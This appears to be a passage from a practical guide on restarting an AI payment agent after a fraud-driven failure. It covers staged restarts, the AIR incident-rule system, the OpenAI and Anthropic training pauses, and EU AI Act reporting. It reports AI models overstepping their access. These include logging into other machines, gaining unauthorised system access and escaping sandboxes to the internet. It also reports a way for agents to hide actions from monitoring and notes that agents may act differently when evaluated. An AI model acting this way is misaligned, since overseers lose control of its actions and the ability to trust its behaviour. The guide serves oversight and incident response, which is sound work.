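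An engineer changes the payment tool so that it takes account numbers only from the verified supplier record. A second check now compares each finished payment instruction with that record before the workflow sends it.

| Condition for a restart | Evidence in the supplier case |
|---|---|
| Staff know the cause or have bounded its scope | The forged letter; a search finds no similar letter and no other payment to the account ending 9082 |
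| Staff have reconciled all outside effects | Bank, ledger and mail records match; the open recall has an owner |
| The original case now gives the right result | The two earlier invoices produce instructions with the correct account, which pass the check; invoice 24 still fails |
| The automated tests include the failure | A regression test, which fails if a later change brings the fault back, pairs a correct invoice with a forged letter |
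| A named person who did not make the fix approves | The finance director signs, after reading the test results |

The company doesn't have to recover the £8,400 before restarting the workflow. A recall can take weeks, and its outcome doesn't affect whether the agent is safe. But staff have to account for every effect of the failed run first, or a new run could pay a bill twice.

The original case should not always pass when it is rerun. If invoice 24 passed after the repair, for example, the engineer would have broken the check. As in a drill, someone should write down the correct results before the rerun, which has to use a simulated bank.

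OpenAI followed a similar procedure with an internal model that works alone for long periods. After the model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. When it replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model logged in to other running machines under its user's name and tried to reach colleagues' machines, without a good reason. A company should decide which misses it will tolerate before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be under more pressure to call them minor.

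A regression test should cover variants of the failure, as the retest after a drill does. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in several incidents during security tests this summer. The company's pre-release audits had not revealed this risk. It has since added tests that target the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An equivalent test for the supplier workflow would use several forged letters with different wording, one of them a scanned image.

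The approver must be someone other than the engineer, for the same reason an outsider should write the script for a drill. But a second person can still make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. The finance director could likewise require a written reason for every alarm staff dismiss during testing.

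### When the cause stays unknown

Suppose the agent's context had been lost, and nobody could tell where the number 9082 came from. The company could keep making payments by hand, or it could restart the agent under restrictions that limit the damage an unexplained fault can do.

The strongest restriction is to remove the agent's bank access. The agent can still read invoices and draft payments, which a clerk then submits. The change has to take effect at once. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that attackers can exploit outdated permissions in systems that check them only at startup. Staff should end all old sessions, then have the agent try to pay £1 into one of the company's own accounts to confirm that the bank or gateway refuses the payment.

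If the agent keeps its bank access, a clerk can approve each payment. At three minutes each, 40 payments take two hours. The clerk has to see the account number from the payment instruction next to the one in the supplier record, not the agent's summary.

Smaller batches limit losses but don't prevent them. With five payments per batch and a cap of £2,000 per payment, the company can lose at most £10,000 in one batch, provided that someone compares the bank's list with the supplier record before the next batch starts. Small batches are useful alongside human approval of payments, but they don't adequately replace it.

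A period without errors does not reveal the cause of the original fault. After 100 correct payments, the true error rate could still be about 3%, by the same calculation as for clean drills. The company should set a date, perhaps three months away, for the finance director to decide whether to make the restrictions permanent, rebuild the workflow or retire it.

### A staged return for the payment workflow

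Even when the cause of the failure is known, the agent should not go straight back to batches of 40. The May guidance notes that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so good test results are incomplete evidence of how the agent will handle real work. The numbers in this plan are illustrative, and a company should set its own based on the size of its payments and the number of its staff.

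| Stage | Batch size | Human control | Stop threshold | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rehearsal | 40 past invoices, simulated bank | A clerk compares every draft with the correct result | 1 wrong account, or 2 other errors | The checks catch all 5 planted forgeries; staff can explain any error |
| 2. Single approval | 5 | A clerk approves each payment and notice | 1 wrong account, or 1 action without approval | 20 payments that match the bank's records the next day |
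| 3. Batch approval | 10 | A clerk compares all accounts, then releases the batch | 1 wrong account or duplicate, or 2 other errors in a batch | 100 matching payments, and one surprise alarm answered in time |
| 4. Sampling | 20 | A clerk checks 5 payments at random before release | 1 wrong account or duplicate, or 3 other errors in a batch | 200 matching payments |
| 5. Normal work | 40 | The ordinary checks | 1 failed account check | A review after three months |

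A wrong account counts toward the threshold even if the clerk catches it before the payment goes out, because the agent still made the mistake. Smaller errors, such as a misspelt reference, need a looser limit, or they would interrupt too many batches.

If the workflow uses the wrong account or creates a duplicate, it goes back to the first stage and must meet all the restart conditions again. If it makes too many small errors, it goes back one stage.

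The workflow moves to the next stage based on the number of payments rather than the number of days, since a week with few payments provides little evidence. At 40 invoices a week, the second, third and fourth stages take eight weeks. If all 320 payments are correct, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 0.9%, and at that rate 31% of full batches would contain at least one error. The check on finished payment instructions therefore has to stay permanently.

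### Turning an incident into a rule

Companies often respond to a failure by adding a rule against it. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically as part of an incident response built into the agent's execution.

An AIR rule has a trigger (the tool whose use activates the rule), a check written in ordinary English, and a remedy. In a rule for supplier payments, the trigger might be the payment tool, the check "the payment went to an account that is not in the supplier record", and the remedy "cancel the payment, then confirm the cancellation with the bank".

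Each time the agent uses a tool, AIR checks the rules for that tool against the current state of the system. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and ends the task. It then writes a guardrail, a second type of rule that describes the risky plan. In later runs, AIR compares each new plan with the guardrails and blocks any plan that matches before the agent acts.

The researchers tested AIR on three types of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. They wrote the rules by hand, based on the risk categories in each test set. The totals below combine their results by category.

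| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedy succeeded | Guardrail prevented a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 that allowed one | 535 (94%) |
| Does household tasks in a simulation | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

These are good results, but 18 of the 25 kinds of coding incident had no remedy to test, often because the harm was irreversible. In one of those categories, the paper reports 25 successful guardrails from 19 detected incidents and doesn't explain the difference.

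When the researchers removed the written remedies and let the agents work out their own, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% on household tasks and from 98% to 77% on browsing tasks. This supports writing remedies before a failure happens.

AIR has two weaknesses for payments. First, it checks for an incident only after the agent has acted, and the check and remedy together took between 17 and 38 seconds on average, long enough for an instant payment to settle. Second, the agent judges its own work, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge becomes less reliable as tasks get more complex. They suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. AIR's rules also added at least 40% to the running time of safe tasks.

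#### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

A rule based on one incident can miss similar incidents or block valid work. When Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write the incident rules, some checks were too narrow, such as "put metal fork in microwave", which misses other dangerous objects. Others were so broad that they treated the microwave itself as a fire hazard. Some remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

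The published tests provide little evidence of how often a generated guardrail makes either mistake. Over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. The guardrails clearly prevented repeats, but they weren't tested on new tasks. AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35, and the researchers ran this test on their own handwritten rules. They report no separate test of whether the generated guardrails block valid work.

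In the supplier case, blocking payments to the account ending 9082 would be too narrow, because the forger can open another account. Blocking any supplier whose mail mentions new bank details would stop genuine changes. The engineer's check avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how the wrong number got into the instruction.

Before turning on a new rule, the company can run it against its last 1,000 correct payments and a dozen variants of the fault. If the rule would have blocked 30 of the correct payments, staff need to decide whether they can review that many. Each rule also needs an owner and a review date, or the company will accumulate rules that nobody is willing to remove.

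### How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted their work

The two AI developers faced the same decision on a much larger scale in August and September 2026. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards.

| | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | External cyber evaluations and, briefly, internal ones; higher-risk training environments | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; two weeks of training on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Training of its most capable models |
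| What restarted | The evaluations and most of the training, by 31 August | Individual workloads in turn; the largest run on 28 August | Training and internal use, on 1 October |
| Stated conditions | Software that blocks escape attempts in real time; stronger isolation; agreed practices for outside testers | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of aligned behaviour | Repair of the flaws that its own test agents found; no internet access |
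| Outside check | A review with METR, still at the planning stage on 31 August | A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, which ended on 11 August | No independent check of the fixes reported by late October |

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic as diverging, because Anthropic had said in mid-August that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But Anthropic's post at the end of August shows that it had paused part of those models' training for several weeks, so in practice the companies differed mainly in how much they stopped.

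OpenAI and Anthropic both restarted work in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a review of each workload, with safety research given priority for the new environments. OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller training runs before it restarted the largest one. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Anthropic kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until it had an updated version of its blocking software.

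Anthropic restarted before it fully understood the cause. For example, it still didn't know to what extent its models had realised they were on the real internet. It relied on barriers that should stop a repeat regardless of the models' reasoning, which amounts to bounding the scope of the fault.

About three weeks after OpenAI's restart in August, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the repaired environment before it resumed. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had found previously unknown software flaws and had reached the live internet. Correcting only the original error would have left those other routes open, which is a strong argument for looking for related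 faults before a restart.

OpenAI also has a useful rule for the period after a restart. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The payment workflow could use the same default, so that staff pause it when they are unsure whether an alert is real.

#### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

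The review covered the monitoring system up to and including 21 July, so it can't confirm that OpenAI met its conditions for either restart. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in late October that the two groups had not verified the fixes. Most of the public evidence about both companies' restarts therefore comes from the companies themselves.

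OpenAI has since begun to formalise the decision. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the October restart, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as a long-term goal. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, sets out a progression from sandboxed research to closely monitored internal use and then public release, much like the stages of the payment plan.

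### Which failures to report outside the organisation

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
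- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. Under Article 26, a company that only uses the system must immediately inform the provider and then the authority.

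The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it takes practical effect when the postponed high-risk rules do, in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

After December 2027, a recruitment agent that rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin would probably cause a reportable incident. The supplier payments probably fall outside both this reporting duty and Article 14, but other duties may apply. For example, if the payment agent had sent a sole trader's bank details to the wrong person, the company might have to report a personal data breach within 72 hours under EU or UK data protection law. Its insurer, its auditors and some customers may also have a contractual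 right to hear about the fraud.

Reporting rules can also affect the restart. During its investigation, Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a high-risk workflow, an engineer who corrects the prompt on the day of the failure could break this rule. The plan should therefore require staff to save a copy of the failed version and decide whether to report the failure before anyone starts the repair.
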